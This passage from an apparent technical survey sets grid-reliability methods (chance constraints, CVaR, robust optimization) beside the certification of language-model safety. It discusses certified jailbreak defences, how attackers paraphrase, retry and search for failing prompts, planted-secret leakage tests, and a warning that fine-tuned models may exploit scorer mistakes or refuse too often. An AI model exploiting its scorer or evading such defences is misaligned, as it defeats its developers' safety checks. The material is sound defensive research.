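Some researchers want to certify the training itself. In the scenario theorems, convexity matters mainly because it limits the number of support scenarios. If a few examples determine the design, the number of decision variables does not matter. *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros, 2014) links this idea to *compression* in learning theory, where a procedure compresses its data if it would produce the same result from a small subset.

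Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 of 10,000 examples and it behaves acceptably on the other 9,900. Those 9,900 are almost a fair test, except that the developer may have picked the 100 after looking at all of them. The union bound corrects for this by counting every subset the developer could have picked. With k examples in the subset, the condition is

C(N, k) × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ≤ β/(N + 1)

With β at one in a million, this certifies a violation probability of at most 5.7%. The much tighter bounds in Campi and Garatti's *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) would certify about 1.7%. They require the compression to be *preferent*, meaning that once the procedure has passed over a subset, no additional example makes it choose that subset. Better mathematics may not improve these bounds much, judging by the title of a later paper, *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026).

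Ordinary neural-network training uses all of its data and is not preferent. Pick-to-Learn gets around this by running any training method inside a loop. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. The loop starts with an initial model and tests it on every example. It moves the example with the worst result into a training subset, trains on that subset, and tests again. It stops when the model behaves acceptably on every example outside the subset. The size of the subset then determines the certificate.

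Like Lamb and colleagues' method for judges, Pick-to-Learn uses all the data for both training and the certificate. Paccagnan and colleagues tried it on four kinds of control problem, including finding the region where a system will end up and designing a controller that completes a mission safely. They report that it gave better designs and certificates than the common methods in many cases.

Using it on a language model would be harder. The loop retrains the model every time it adds to the subset, although *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) describes a version that adds several examples at a time. The initial model must not have learned from the examples, which is difficult to ensure for a model trained on much of the internet. The judge has to detect failures and rank them by severity. Because responses are random, each example would also have to include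 the random numbers used to generate the response, or a model could pass by luck.

The certificate also needs a lot of data when the limit is strict. For a limit of one in a million, with the same β, the developer would need about 17 million examples even if the initial model behaved acceptably on all of them and the subset stayed empty.

### When more samples do not help

For some design procedures, no number of samples is enough. In *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, Berger and Jungers (2025) study when a procedure is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that for any ε and β there is a sample size that guarantees the limit, whatever the distribution. A compression to a fixed number of scenarios is sufficient, and so is a finite *VC dimension*, which measures how many constraints the possible designs can satisfy or violate in every combination. They prove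 that neither condition is necessary.

They also found a condition that every PAC procedure must meet. Suppose there are 2N equally likely constraints, and the design satisfies only the ones the engineer samples, whichever those are. N samples cover at most half of the constraints, so the design fails at least half the time. If such sets of constraints can be arbitrarily large, this can happen for any number of samples, so the procedure is not PAC.

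One example is a path that must avoid a barrier at an unknown angle. A planner that finds the shortest path around the sampled barriers leaves so little clearance that the path hits barriers at angles between the sampled ones, and more samples do not fix this. A planner restricted to parabolas is probably approximately correct (PAC), because the one sampled barrier that touches the best parabola determines the whole path.

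A developer who patches each known jailbreak so narrowly that a slight rewording still works is in the same position as the first planner. The model passes every test it has already seen, but that is little evidence that it will resist the next attack. Real training usually generalizes better than that, but the theory doesn't guarantee this. Pick-to-Learn would at least reveal the problem, because the loop would keep adding examples until it had used nearly all of them, and the certified violation probability would be close to 100%.

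## Limiting severity as well as frequency: conditional value at risk

A chance constraint limits how often violations occur but not how large they are. Suppose the example line carries 80 MW in 98% of hours under either of two schedules. In the other 2%, it carries 101 MW under schedule A and 150 MW under schedule B. Because both schedules overload the line equally often, any choice of ε either accepts both, as 5% does, or rejects both, as 1% does. An operator would much prefer A because, as Bienstock and colleagues note, how fast a line overheats depends on the size of the overload.

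### Averaging the worst cases

The *value at risk* (VaR) at level ε is the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε. If the loss is the flow on the example line and its errors are normally distributed, the 5% VaR is 96.4 MW. Geng and Xie point out that a chance constraint on a single condition is a limit on VaR. For example, requiring at most a 5% chance of exceeding 100 MW is the same as requiring a 5% VaR of at most 100 MW.

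*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst ε share of cases. Under schedule B, the worst 5% of hours consists of 2% at 150 MW and 3% at 80 MW, which average 108 MW. Under schedule A, the average is 88.4 MW. If the 5% CVaR is limited to 100 MW, only schedule A is acceptable.

| Flow on the line | Chance of an overload | 5% VaR | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 2% | 80 MW | 88.4 MW |
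| Schedule B | 2% | 80 MW | 108 MW |
| Normal errors | 2.3% | 96.4 MW | 100.6 MW |
| Heavy-tailed errors | 2.0% | 93.6 MW | 102.4 MW |

The last two rows use the forecast flow of 80 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW. With normal errors, the schedule satisfies a 5% chance constraint but violates the CVaR constraint by 0.6 MW. The operator would have to lower the forecast flow to 79.4 MW to satisfy CVaR, while the chance constraint allows 83.6 MW. A chance constraint with ε at about 2% would give the same result as CVaR when errors are normal, so CVaR adds nothing in that case. It matters when the tail has a different shape. Under the heavy-tailed curve used earlier (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), VaR falls and CVaR rises, so the chance constraint would allow more flow than before and CVaR would allow less.

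A CVaR limit can still allow a large overload. If schedule B's 150 MW occurred in 1% of hours instead of 2%, the worst 5% of hours would average 94 MW and the schedule would pass, because spare capacity in the rest of those hours would offset the overload. An operator can prevent this by choosing a smaller ε, or by counting only the megawatts above the rating and limiting their CVaR to a small positive number.

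### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Averaging the worst cases seems to require finding the VaR first, which is as hard as handling the chance constraint. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed this step in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000), with the formula

CVaR = min over t of ( t + E[(loss − t)₊] / ε )

where E means the average and (loss − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not. Raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(loss > t)/ε times as much. The two effects balance when P(loss > t) equals ε, so the best t is the VaR, and the second term is then the average excess over it in the worst ε share. For schedule B the best t is 80 MW, and the formula gives 80 + (0.02 × 70)/0.05 = 108 MW.

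The formula is easy to optimize because it is convex. A count of violations jumps from 0 to 1 at the rating, and a solver cannot tell from the count whether a small change to a schedule helped. The excess over t rises in a straight line instead. If the flow is linear in the generator outputs, each scenario's excess is a convex function of the outputs and t together, and so is the average of these functions. With N sampled errors, the limit on the example line becomes

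t + (u₁ + … + u_N) / (εN) ≤ 100, with uᵢ ≥ flowᵢ − t and uᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

All these conditions are linear, so the solver can choose the outputs, t and every uᵢ at once.

### Why a CVaR limit implies the chance constraint

Let g be the flow minus the rating, and suppose its CVaR at level ε is at most zero. Then some t satisfies t + E[(g − t)₊]/ε ≤ 0. The second term cannot be negative, so t is at most zero. If t is below zero, the excess (g − t)₊ is larger than −t whenever there is a violation, so

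(−t) × P(g > 0) ≤ E[(g − t)₊] ≤ (−t) × ε

Dividing by −t gives P(g > 0) ≤ ε, which is the chance constraint. If t is zero, the average overload is zero, so violations have probability zero.

Nemirovski and Shapiro prove this for a family of convex bounds on the violation probability, of which CVaR is the least conservative. An exponential bound, related to the entropic risk that appears in some work on fine-tuning, is more conservative.

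The proof requires the true CVaR, though, and an operator normally has only an estimate. Geng and Xie write that nobody knows exactly how many samples make the estimate safe. With ε at 1%, only about 20 of the 2,048 samples in their grid comparison fall in the tail.

### Weighing overloads and shortages

Grid engineers can also account for severity with weighted chance constraints. *Optimal Power Flow with Weighted Chance Constraints and General Policies* (Roald, Misra and colleagues, 2015) gives each overload a weight and limits the average weight. If every overload has weight 1, this is the ordinary chance constraint. If the weight is the overload in megawatts, schedule B's average weight is 50 times schedule A's. If the weight is the square of the overload, it is 2,500 times schedule A's.

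They prove that the problem stays convex for any convex weight, even when generators follow complicated rules, such as calling on extra reserves only after a large wind forecast error. On a standard test grid, the weighted constraint led to fewer severe overloads than the ordinary one, and a more flexible rule for the generators reduced the cost at the same level of risk.

*Expected unserved energy* applies the same idea to shortages. It is the average number of megawatt-hours a year that customers want and do not get. Suppose two grids each have one three-hour shortage per decade, but the first falls short by 100 MW and the second by 10,000 MW. Both meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard, but expected unserved energy is 30 megawatt-hours a year on the first grid and 3,000 on the second. Australia's national electricity market uses this measure for its reliability standard, which allows 0.002%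 of the energy demanded in a year to go unserved, equivalent to about ten minutes of average demand.

However, an average over years can hide a disaster. A grid that fails to supply 3,000 megawatt-hours every year has the same expected unserved energy as one that fails to supply 300,000 once a century, but the second grid's CVaR for the worst 1% of years is 100 times higher.

### Limiting the tail with a filter

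Applied to an assistant, CVaR needs a judge that scores how harmful a response is instead of giving a yes or no. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use such scores to extend the threshold method from the previous section. They assume that people's ratings are correct but too expensive to collect for every response, so a cheap automatic scorer has to do the filtering. The method has three steps:

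1. Generate several responses to each calibration prompt, and have both people and the automatic scorer rate them.
2. For each possible threshold, discard the responses that the automatic scorer rates at or above it, and record the worst human rating among the rest. If none remain, the model refuses, which counts as zero harm.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts, add a margin for sampling error, and choose the loosest threshold that stays within the target.

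In use, the system draws responses until one scores below the threshold. If one in four passes, it needs four draws on average.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, with 40 responses to each from LLaMA 2 7B. They used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and deliberately biased versions of it as the automated scorer. They set targets between 0.15 and 0.35 for the average toxicity of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases, and used 60% of the prompts to choose the threshold. On the other 40%, the average for the worst cases stayed within the target. The more closely the two sets of scores matched, the fewer responses the system needed to draw.

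A bad automatic scorer makes the method less efficient but doesn't invalidate its guarantee. The guarantee for the preferred version is only asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact as the number of calibration prompts grows without limit. Two more cautious versions have guarantees that hold for any number of calibration prompts. All three versions require the mix of prompts to stay the same.

### Training on the worst responses

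A developer can also train the model itself to improve its worst responses. The usual starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to raise the average score its responses get from a second model fitted to people's preferences. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead raises the average score over the worst share of responses to each prompt, and lets the user choose that share when running the model. The method uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula directly. A small extra network predicts t for each prompt and share, and training penalizes responses that score below t.

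They tested one version on Llama-3.1-8B with a harmlessness scorer that gives safer responses higher scores. For each test prompt, they drew 64 responses and averaged the lowest 20% of the scores (13 responses).

| Model | Average score of the worst 20% |
|---|---|
| Original model | −2.70 |
| Original model, told in the prompt to limit tail risk | 1.10 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.68 |
| Liu and colleagues' adjustable model | 8.68 |

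This is a large improvement, and asking the model to be careful achieved only about a third of it. However, the score measures only harmlessness, so a model that refused too often could still do well. Liu and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

Their objective is also limited because it takes the CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. Suppose one prompt in a hundred always produces a response with a harm score of 100, and all other responses score 0. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 1, but the worst 1% of all responses averages 100. A model could therefore do well on this objective and still respond harmfully to a few prompts that anyone can exploit.

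*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of harm scores across prompts with that of a reference model, and can give extra weight to the tail. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way with CVaR weights gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, an existing method that limits average harm. However, its average harm scores were slightly worse than with Safe RLHF, and its answers were less helpful. The 97% was also measured with the scorer used in training. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, an independent judge preferred the CVaR version in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 25%, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs.

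### What the harm scores mean

Megawatts can be averaged, but harm scores often cannot. Chittepu and colleagues fit their scorer to people's choices between pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(people judge A more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

A difference of 4.6 points therefore means that 99% of people agree about which response is worse. Suppose 99% agree that an insult is worse than a polite answer, and 99% agree that instructions for a weapon are worse than an insult. The three responses then score 0, 4.6 and 9.2. If the worst 5% of one model's responses are all insults, and the worst 5% of another's are half polite answers and half weapon instructions, both models have a CVaR of 4.6. The scores measure how much people agree, which is a poor guide to how much damage each response does.

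Chen and colleagues raise this problem themselves, noting that RLHF rewards capture the order of people's preferences but not their strength. A chance constraint doesn't need their strength, because any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the same responses above the cutoff.

### Too few cases in the tail

Even with a perfect scale, rare catastrophes make CVaR hard to estimate. Suppose one in a million of the example assistant's responses is a violation, and nearly all violations do $1,000 of harm, but one response in 10 billion helps with an attack that does $100 billion of harm. The CVaR, the average harm in the worst millionth of responses, is then about $10 million, almost all of it from an event that occurs about once in three years. A developer who judged 100 million responses would have a 99% chance of missing that event, and would then estimate the CVaR at about $1,000.

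The published tests are far from this range. Liu and colleagues note that energy studies often use the worst 1% to 10% of cases, but the strictest setting Liu and colleagues trained was 10%. CVaR can also be infinite for some distributions, as it would be for every schedule if wind errors followed the Cauchy distribution. A cap on the score, which Chen and colleagues assume, prevents this, but then all harms above the cap count the same.

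Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2024), in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, reduce the number of samples needed by drawing only from a region that contains every plausible violation. For an insurer, that region might be the cases in which at least one client has a very large loss. Nobody can specify such a region for the prompts that lead to catastrophe, so a developer would have to wait for such cases to occur or extrapolate from milder ones.

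### The case for a graded scale

A yes-or-no judge still uses a severity scale, one that gives an insult and weapon instructions the same weight. Even a crude scale, with each level ten times worse than the one below, would usually be more accurate. Graded scores also help in training. A batch of 64 responses will almost never contain a one-in-a-million violation, so a count of violations gives the developer nothing to improve. But some responses in the batch are always worse than others, and graded scores can reflect that difference.

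When a developer can measure a harm, such as the money an agent wastes on purchases or the records it destroys while managing files, CVaR works much as it does on the grid. For harms that people can rank but not measure, separate chance constraints for each level of severity are a better choice. Aviation regulators already do this. EASA's guidance allows a "major" failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. An AI developer could set similar limits without deciding how many insults are as bad as one set of weapon instructions, though the strictest limit would still be the hardest to check.

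## Guarding against a wrong distribution and against adversaries

The methods described so far rely on a distribution or on samples from one, and either can be wrong, as ERCOT's outage figures were in February 2021. Engineers guard against this by requiring a design to work for every case, or every distribution, in a chosen set. For language models, this approach can handle modest changes in what people ask, but it helps much less against someone searching for a prompt that makes the model fail.

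### Covering every case in a set

Robust optimization replaces the probability with the requirement

g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 for every ξ in U

where U is the *uncertainty set*. If the operator of the example line decides to cover all forecast errors up to 30 MW, the forecast flow can be at most 70 MW. The operator doesn't need to know how likely each error is. But the guarantee says nothing about an error of 31 MW, so the choice of U matters a great deal.

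The N−1 rule is grid operators' best-known uncertainty set. According to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, the components that remain after a failure must be able to cope without breaking the grid's security limits. Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, run side by side. If one fails, the other must carry everything, so together they may carry only 100 MW. After a failure, the grid may be unable to survive another, and the operator must then restore N−1 security as soon as reasonably practicable.

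This uncertainty set is a finite list, so a computer can check all of it. The Polish model has 3,514 lines, so covering the loss of any single line takes 3,514 checks, but covering every pair would take about 6.2 million. The rule also gives every line equal weight, whether it fails every year or once a century. It would not have prevented the Iberian blackout, which involved several losses in quick succession.

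Covering every combination of errors can be far too expensive. Suppose 100 wind farms can each raise or lower the flow on the example line by up to 1 MW. Together they could raise it by 100 MW, so a fully robust schedule leaves the line empty. A *budgeted* uncertainty set assumes a smaller total, such as 30 MW, as if at most 30 farms had their worst error at once. The line can then carry 70 MW. If the errors are independent and average zero, the chance of exceeding the budget is at most 1.1%, whatever the shape of their distributions. This bound no longer applies if a single storm affects every farm.

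### Bounded errors in the model

Robust control deals with errors in the engineer's model of the system. A controller acts on the grid, and the grid's response feeds back to the controller. Engineers divide this loop into a known part, M, and an unknown part, Δ (delta), which represents the difference between the model and the real system. The *gain* of each part is the most it can amplify a signal. If both parts are stable on their own, the small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop is stable when

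gain of M × gain of Δ < 1

Each trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance by at most this product, γ, so its total effect is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times its original size. If M has a gain of 0.8 and Δ a gain of at most 1, the total effect is at most five times the original disturbance.

With a gain of 0.8, M can tolerate any model error with a gain below 1/0.8, or 1.25. *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems* (2024) calls this limit the robust stability margin. The certificate covers even errors nobody has thought of, if their gain is below this margin. But it guarantees only that disturbances stay bounded, and a disturbance that grows fivefold may still overload a line.

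The condition is also conservative, because it ignores timing and because feedback often counteracts a disturbance. *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (2025), a paper on the electronics that connect equipment such as solar panels to the grid, points out that engineers who know both parts of a loop can check its stability directly.

### Covering every distribution in a set

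*Distributionally robust* optimization keeps the permitted probability ε but requires the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in an *ambiguity set*. The simplest such set contains every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. The margin is then

√((1 − ε)/ε) × σ

For ε = 5%, the multiplier is √19, or 4.36, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution. The example line can therefore carry a forecast flow of 56.4 MW instead of 83.6 MW.

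In the worst distribution, the error is +43.6 MW in 5% of hours and −2.3 MW in the rest, which gives a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 MW. With any smaller margin, a slight variation on this distribution would overload the line more than 5% of the time. Real wind errors don't behave like this, so *The Value of Including Unimodality Information in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (Li, Jiang and Mathieu, 2018) also requires the distribution to have a single peak. If the peak is at the mean, the paper's formula gives a multiplier of 2.76.

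| What the operator assumes | Multiplier at 5% | Highest forecast flow | Multiplier at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.645 | 83.6 MW | 4.75 |
| Known mean and variance, one peak at the mean | 2.76 | 72.4 MW | 667 |
| Known mean and variance only | 4.36 | 56.4 MW | 1,000 |

Assuming that the distribution has a single peak recovers more than half of the lost capacity when the allowed violation probability is 5%. When it is one in a million, both robust margins are thousands of megawatts, so neither is useful.

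The mean and variance also discard most of the information in a sample. A *Wasserstein* ambiguity set starts from the sample itself and includes every distribution that can be made by moving the sampled points by no more than a certain average distance, the radius. Suppose the operator has 100 sampled errors and chooses a radius of 0.2 MW. An imagined opponent can then move the points by 20 MW in total, and does the most damage by moving those closest to an overload. If the closest five are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 MW away, pushing all five over the limit takes exactly 20 MW, so the schedule just meets a 5% limit. In general, a schedule passes if

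average distance to an overload, among the closest ε share of samples ≥ radius / ε

*Certified Safety Radii in Forecast-Error Space* (2026) uses an equivalent condition to schedule generators on a grid that must also remain stable. A larger sample justifies a smaller radius, but the radius is divided by ε, so a strict limit can require an impractically large distance. With a radius of 0.2 MW and ε set to one in a million, the required distance is 200,000 MW.

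*Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy* (Brock, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a third kind of set, which contains every distribution under which the observed sample would not be too surprising. In the paper's example, an operator with 100 samples who wants 90% reliability must satisfy the constraints in 98 of them.

### What the protection costs on a grid

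Li and colleagues tested four ways of scheduling a 118-bus grid with a 5% limit on the probability of violating each constraint. They used two sets of wind forecast errors, one from Germany, where forecasts were good, and one from a Europe-wide dataset with poorer forecasts and strong correlation between wind farms. They checked each schedule on 5,000 errors drawn separately from those used to design it. The table gives averages over three runs.

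| Schedule | Cost, German data | Any constraint violated | Cost, European data | Any constraint violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 3,310 | 18.2% | 3,520 | 18.2% |
| Mean, variance and one peak | 3,343 | 2.9% | 3,736 | 4.4% |
| Mean and variance only | 3,467 | 0.3% | 4,141 | 0.8% |
| Robust set built from scenarios | 4,937 | 0.0% | 5,926 | 0.0% |

Assuming that the distribution has one peak reduced the cost of the distributionally robust schedule by 3.6% on the German data and 9.8% on the European data. The normal schedule may still have met its limits despite the 18.2%, because each limit covered one constraint and the table counts a violation of any of them. By that count, both distributionally robust schedules were stricter than necessary.

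The one-peak schedule took about eight minutes to compute on the German data, compared with 11 seconds without the one-peak assumption, and about three hours on average in the hardest test on a 300-bus grid. Li and colleagues developed faster approximations whose schedules cost only slightly more.

However, approximations can erase the method's advantage. On a 14-bus grid, Brock and colleagues found that an approximate method based on the mean and variance cost more than satisfying the constraints for all 10,000 sampled errors. An approximate Wasserstein method also cost more when ε was small.

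### Modest shifts in what people ask

Some protection against a wrong distribution requires no optimization at all. Suppose a developer tests the assistant on last month's prompt distribution, P, and next month's is P′. If no prompt becomes more than k times as common, then

P′(violation) = Σ P′(q) × R(q) ≤ k × Σ P(q) × R(q) = k × P(violation)

This is a *likelihood-ratio bound*. A developer who wants to allow for a fourfold shift can aim for one violation per 4 million requests in tests, and the assistant will still meet its limit of one per million. The bound holds for any model, provided the model and the judge stay the same.

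It also limits the risk to groups of users. If a group sends 1% of all requests, any prompt is at most 100 times as common in the group's requests as in all requests, so the group's violation rate is at most 100 times the overall rate. In the earlier example of people in a mental-health crisis, the group's rate was about 50 times the overall rate.

The risk rises k-fold only if the prompts that become more common include all the risky ones. The exact worst case is the CVaR of the query risk at level 1/k. For k = 4, this is the average query risk in the riskiest quarter of the traffic.

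The bound fails for new prompts, because a prompt that never occurred before has become infinitely more common. Exact wordings change all the time, so a developer would have to apply the bound to kinds of request and assume that the average query risk within each kind stays the same. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary drift in coding questions, but not for a use nobody had thought of when the developer ran the tests.

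### Training for a shifted distribution

Developers can also allow for shifts during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the one people preferred more likely. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, instead train for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set around the data:

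minimize, over models, the largest average loss under any P in the set

They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by one automatic scorer, then evaluated them on different objectives. They report that their Wasserstein and relative-entropy versions consistently outperformed ordinary DPO. In theory, for a simplified type of model, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

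This training lowers the average loss under the worst distribution, but it does not impose a chance constraint because its objective does not limit how often the model gives a harmful response. The ambiguity set also determines which shifts the training covers. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the relative-entropy version only reweights existing examples, while the Wasserstein version can also move to nearby ones, and warns that "robustness to represented shifts is not universal alignment". In their work on the grid, Brock and colleagues avoid sets that only reweight existing examples because such sets may exclude the true distribution. This problem is worse for preference data, where whole topics can be missing.

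### Certified defences against small changes to a prompt

Other methods protect individual prompts by guaranteeing that a safety filter's verdict will stay the same if someone makes a limited number of changes to the text. *CluCERT* (2025) defines the *certified radius* as the number of tokens that can change without affecting the verdict. Other work uses edit distance, which also counts insertions and deletions. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes classifiers whose scores can change by only a limited amount per edit, much as a bounded gain limits the effect of a disturbance.

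One certified defence, erase-and-check, uses a filter to check the prompt and versions of it with up to d tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker added d or fewer tokens to a harmful request, one version is the original request, so the defence blocks the disguised request whenever the filter would have flagged the original. This takes d + 1 checks if the added text can only be at the end. If it can be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, covering up to three added tokens takes 166,751 checks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) includes erase-and-check among the defences that tend to refuse harmless requests.

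A method that takes less computation runs the filter on many copies of the prompt, each containing a random subset of the tokens, and takes a majority vote. An attacker who changes r tokens affects only the copies that include at least one of them. If each copy keeps 10% of the tokens, about 0.9ʳ of the copies are unaffected, which is 53% for six changed tokens and 48% for seven. The result is guaranteed only if most copies are unaffected, so the guarantee covers at most six changes, even if the filter is always right about unaffected copies. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, changing one token affects most copies, so there is no guarantee against even a single change.

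Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, measured how much this reduces usefulness. A model given 70% of the tokens scored 68% on a multiple-choice exam, but one given 10% scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They report certified radii much larger than six, but their theorem uses a weaker condition than the one derived in their proof, so those radii are not guarantees.

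Lin and colleagues analyse defences that randomly alter several copies of a prompt, let the model answer each one and refuse if at least half of the answers are refusals. With N copies, the defence refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if each altered copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

This is 89% for ten copies and ε = 5%, and 76% for 100 copies and ε at one in a million. The formula is correct, but nobody knows the refusal probability for an attack that doesn't exist yet. If that probability is only 40%, adding copies makes the defence worse. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) examines the same weakness in an earlier defence, SmoothLLM, whose certificate assumes that an attack stops working after a certain number of changes. The paper replaces this with a probabilistic assumption.

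Certification can also apply to a filter's internal numbers instead of its text input. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) trained a toxicity classifier so that each step shrinks any earlier disturbance, as in the small-gain theorem. This raised the share of comments with a certified verdict from 41% to 59%. The proof covers only a simple linear classifier and small changes to the numbers that represent each token, and these changes don't correspond to any fixed number of words. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins and Ekka (2026) drew boxes around the internal representations of known harmful prompts and checked whether three classifiers would flag everything inside. The classifiers had good test scores, but every box contained points that the classifier would let through. Some of those points may not correspond to any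 real prompt.

A certificate that covers six tokens is far too narrow for an assistant, because a paraphrase can change nearly every token and keep the meaning. Angell and colleagues found that rewording alone can greatly change the query risk.

### Why an attacker is different from a bad forecast

The wind may differ from the forecast, but it does not search for the operator's mistakes. An attacker does, so what matters is the highest query risk of any prompt instead of the average. A limit on the average says very little about the highest. If the overall violation probability is at most ε, then for any prompt q

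R(q) ≤ ε / P(q)

If ε is one in a million and a prompt makes up one in a billion requests, the bound on that prompt's probability of violation is 1,000. A probability can't exceed 1, so the prompt could produce a violation every time. The likelihood-ratio bound doesn't help either, because an attacker who sends only this prompt makes it a billion times as common.

Attackers can also retry. To keep the chance of a violation in 1,000 attempts below 1%, a developer would need a query risk of at most about one in 100,000 for *every* prompt the attacker might use.

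Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study how hard it is to certify that a model will not reveal a secret in response to any prompt. They prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete even when responses are not random, so no known fast method works for every model. This is a worst-case result, and they also identify restricted kinds of model that a computer can certify quickly.

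In their experiments, they planted secrets in models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts. In 30 combinations of model and secret, at least one response revealed the secret. Testing only 256 of the prompts, chosen at random, would on average miss every leak in 41% of those combinations.

### Can a developer prevent every harmful response?

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that jailbreaks are unavoidable under reasonable assumptions. Their argument has four steps:

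1. Safety training makes harmful responses less likely but doesn't remove them. For a harmful topic, the model still gives some probability to many different harmful texts.
2. The model's probabilities for all its possible responses can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The point is in the "harmful zone" if the harmful responses have a total probability above a small threshold.
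3. By rewording the request, an attacker can move the point a certain distance towards the harmful zone.
4. If there are many more harmful responses than safe ones, almost the whole space is inside the harmful zone or within that distance of it.

The attacker's chance of success is then at least

1 − γ × s

where s is an upper limit on the share of the space that is out of the attacker's reach, and γ is the most that training concentrates models there, compared with choosing points at random.

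The first step is well supported, because Angell and colleagues' repeated sampling produced harmful answers to many requests that looked safe in a greedy test. The third step is an assumption, and it grants the attacker much of what the argument is supposed to prove. The result also depends heavily on γ. If s is one in a million but training makes models a million times more concentrated in that region, the formula gives a lower bound of zero. Safety training aims to concentrate models there. Su and colleagues acknowledge this condition and say their framework may not fully cover conversations with several turns.

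The theorem helps explain why training has been a weak defence, though it does not show that every model can be jailbroken. Even the paper's improved training method reduced the average success rate of attacks on one benchmark only from 42% to 37%.

Filters have a similar problem. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that more filtering reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter tested. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses cryptography to prove that no efficient filter can recognize certain harmful prompts. But the proof is for specially constructed models, some of which cooperate with the attacker, and the paper concedes that their behaviour is contrived.

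These arguments are good reasons to distrust a promise that a general assistant will never give a harmful response. They don't rule out a limit of one harmful response in a million, because a chance constraint allows some violations. But nobody has shown how to prove that a general assistant meets such a limit against attackers either.

### Restricting what the model can do

A developer can give a much stronger guarantee by limiting what the model is *able* to do. No prompt can make an agent delete a record if it has read-only access to the database, or spend more than $100 a day if its payment account has that limit. The uncertainty set is then every sequence of actions that the surrounding software permits, and the developer chooses what it permits. The developer can treat the model as an unknown component, like Δ in the small-gain theorem, and still limit its effect.

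Feng and Stiller describe a similar restriction on inputs. The software passes a prompt to the model only if it is on a declared list, and gives a fixed safe reply to everything else. Certifying the system for all prompts then requires certifying only those on the list. With 4,096 permitted prompts and no randomness in the responses, the developer can run them all. The test conditions must match actual use, though. In one of 48 cases, Feng and Stiller reached a different verdict when they processed prompts in batches instead of one at a time.

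These guarantees depend on the software that enforces them and on whether the developer has considered what the permitted actions can do in combination. A thousand agents that can each spend $100 a day can together spend $100,000 a day, and an agent that can read private records and send email can leak those records without deleting anything. Restrictions help less with an assistant that answers questions, because the harm is in the text and a fixed list of prompts would exclude most of what people want to ask.

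## Imposing the limit on a language model

A developer can impose a chance constraint while training a language model, while sampling its responses, or just before the model acts on something outside the conversation, and researchers have tried all three. The same small percentage means something different in each case, and it often doesn't measure how often the model does harm, which is what a user would care about.

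### Training: from average cost to a limit on regressions

The older approach limits an average. Safe RLHF, which dates from 2023, uses one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score its harm, or cost. It then maximizes average helpfulness subject to a limit on average cost, by turning the limit into a penalty:

average helpfulness − λ × (average cost − limit)

Training raises the penalty weight λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below. Besides objecting to averages, Entesari and Fazlyab point out that λ rises only after a violation has happened.

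Their own method starts from a reference model and a set of safety examples, each pairing a prompt with a desired response, such as a refusal. For example i, the damage done by further training is

Dᵢ = ln P(response | prompt) under the reference model − ln P(response | prompt) under the new model

A damage of 0.1 means that the desired response has become about 10% less likely. The chance constraint is

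share of safety examples with Dᵢ > τ ≤ α

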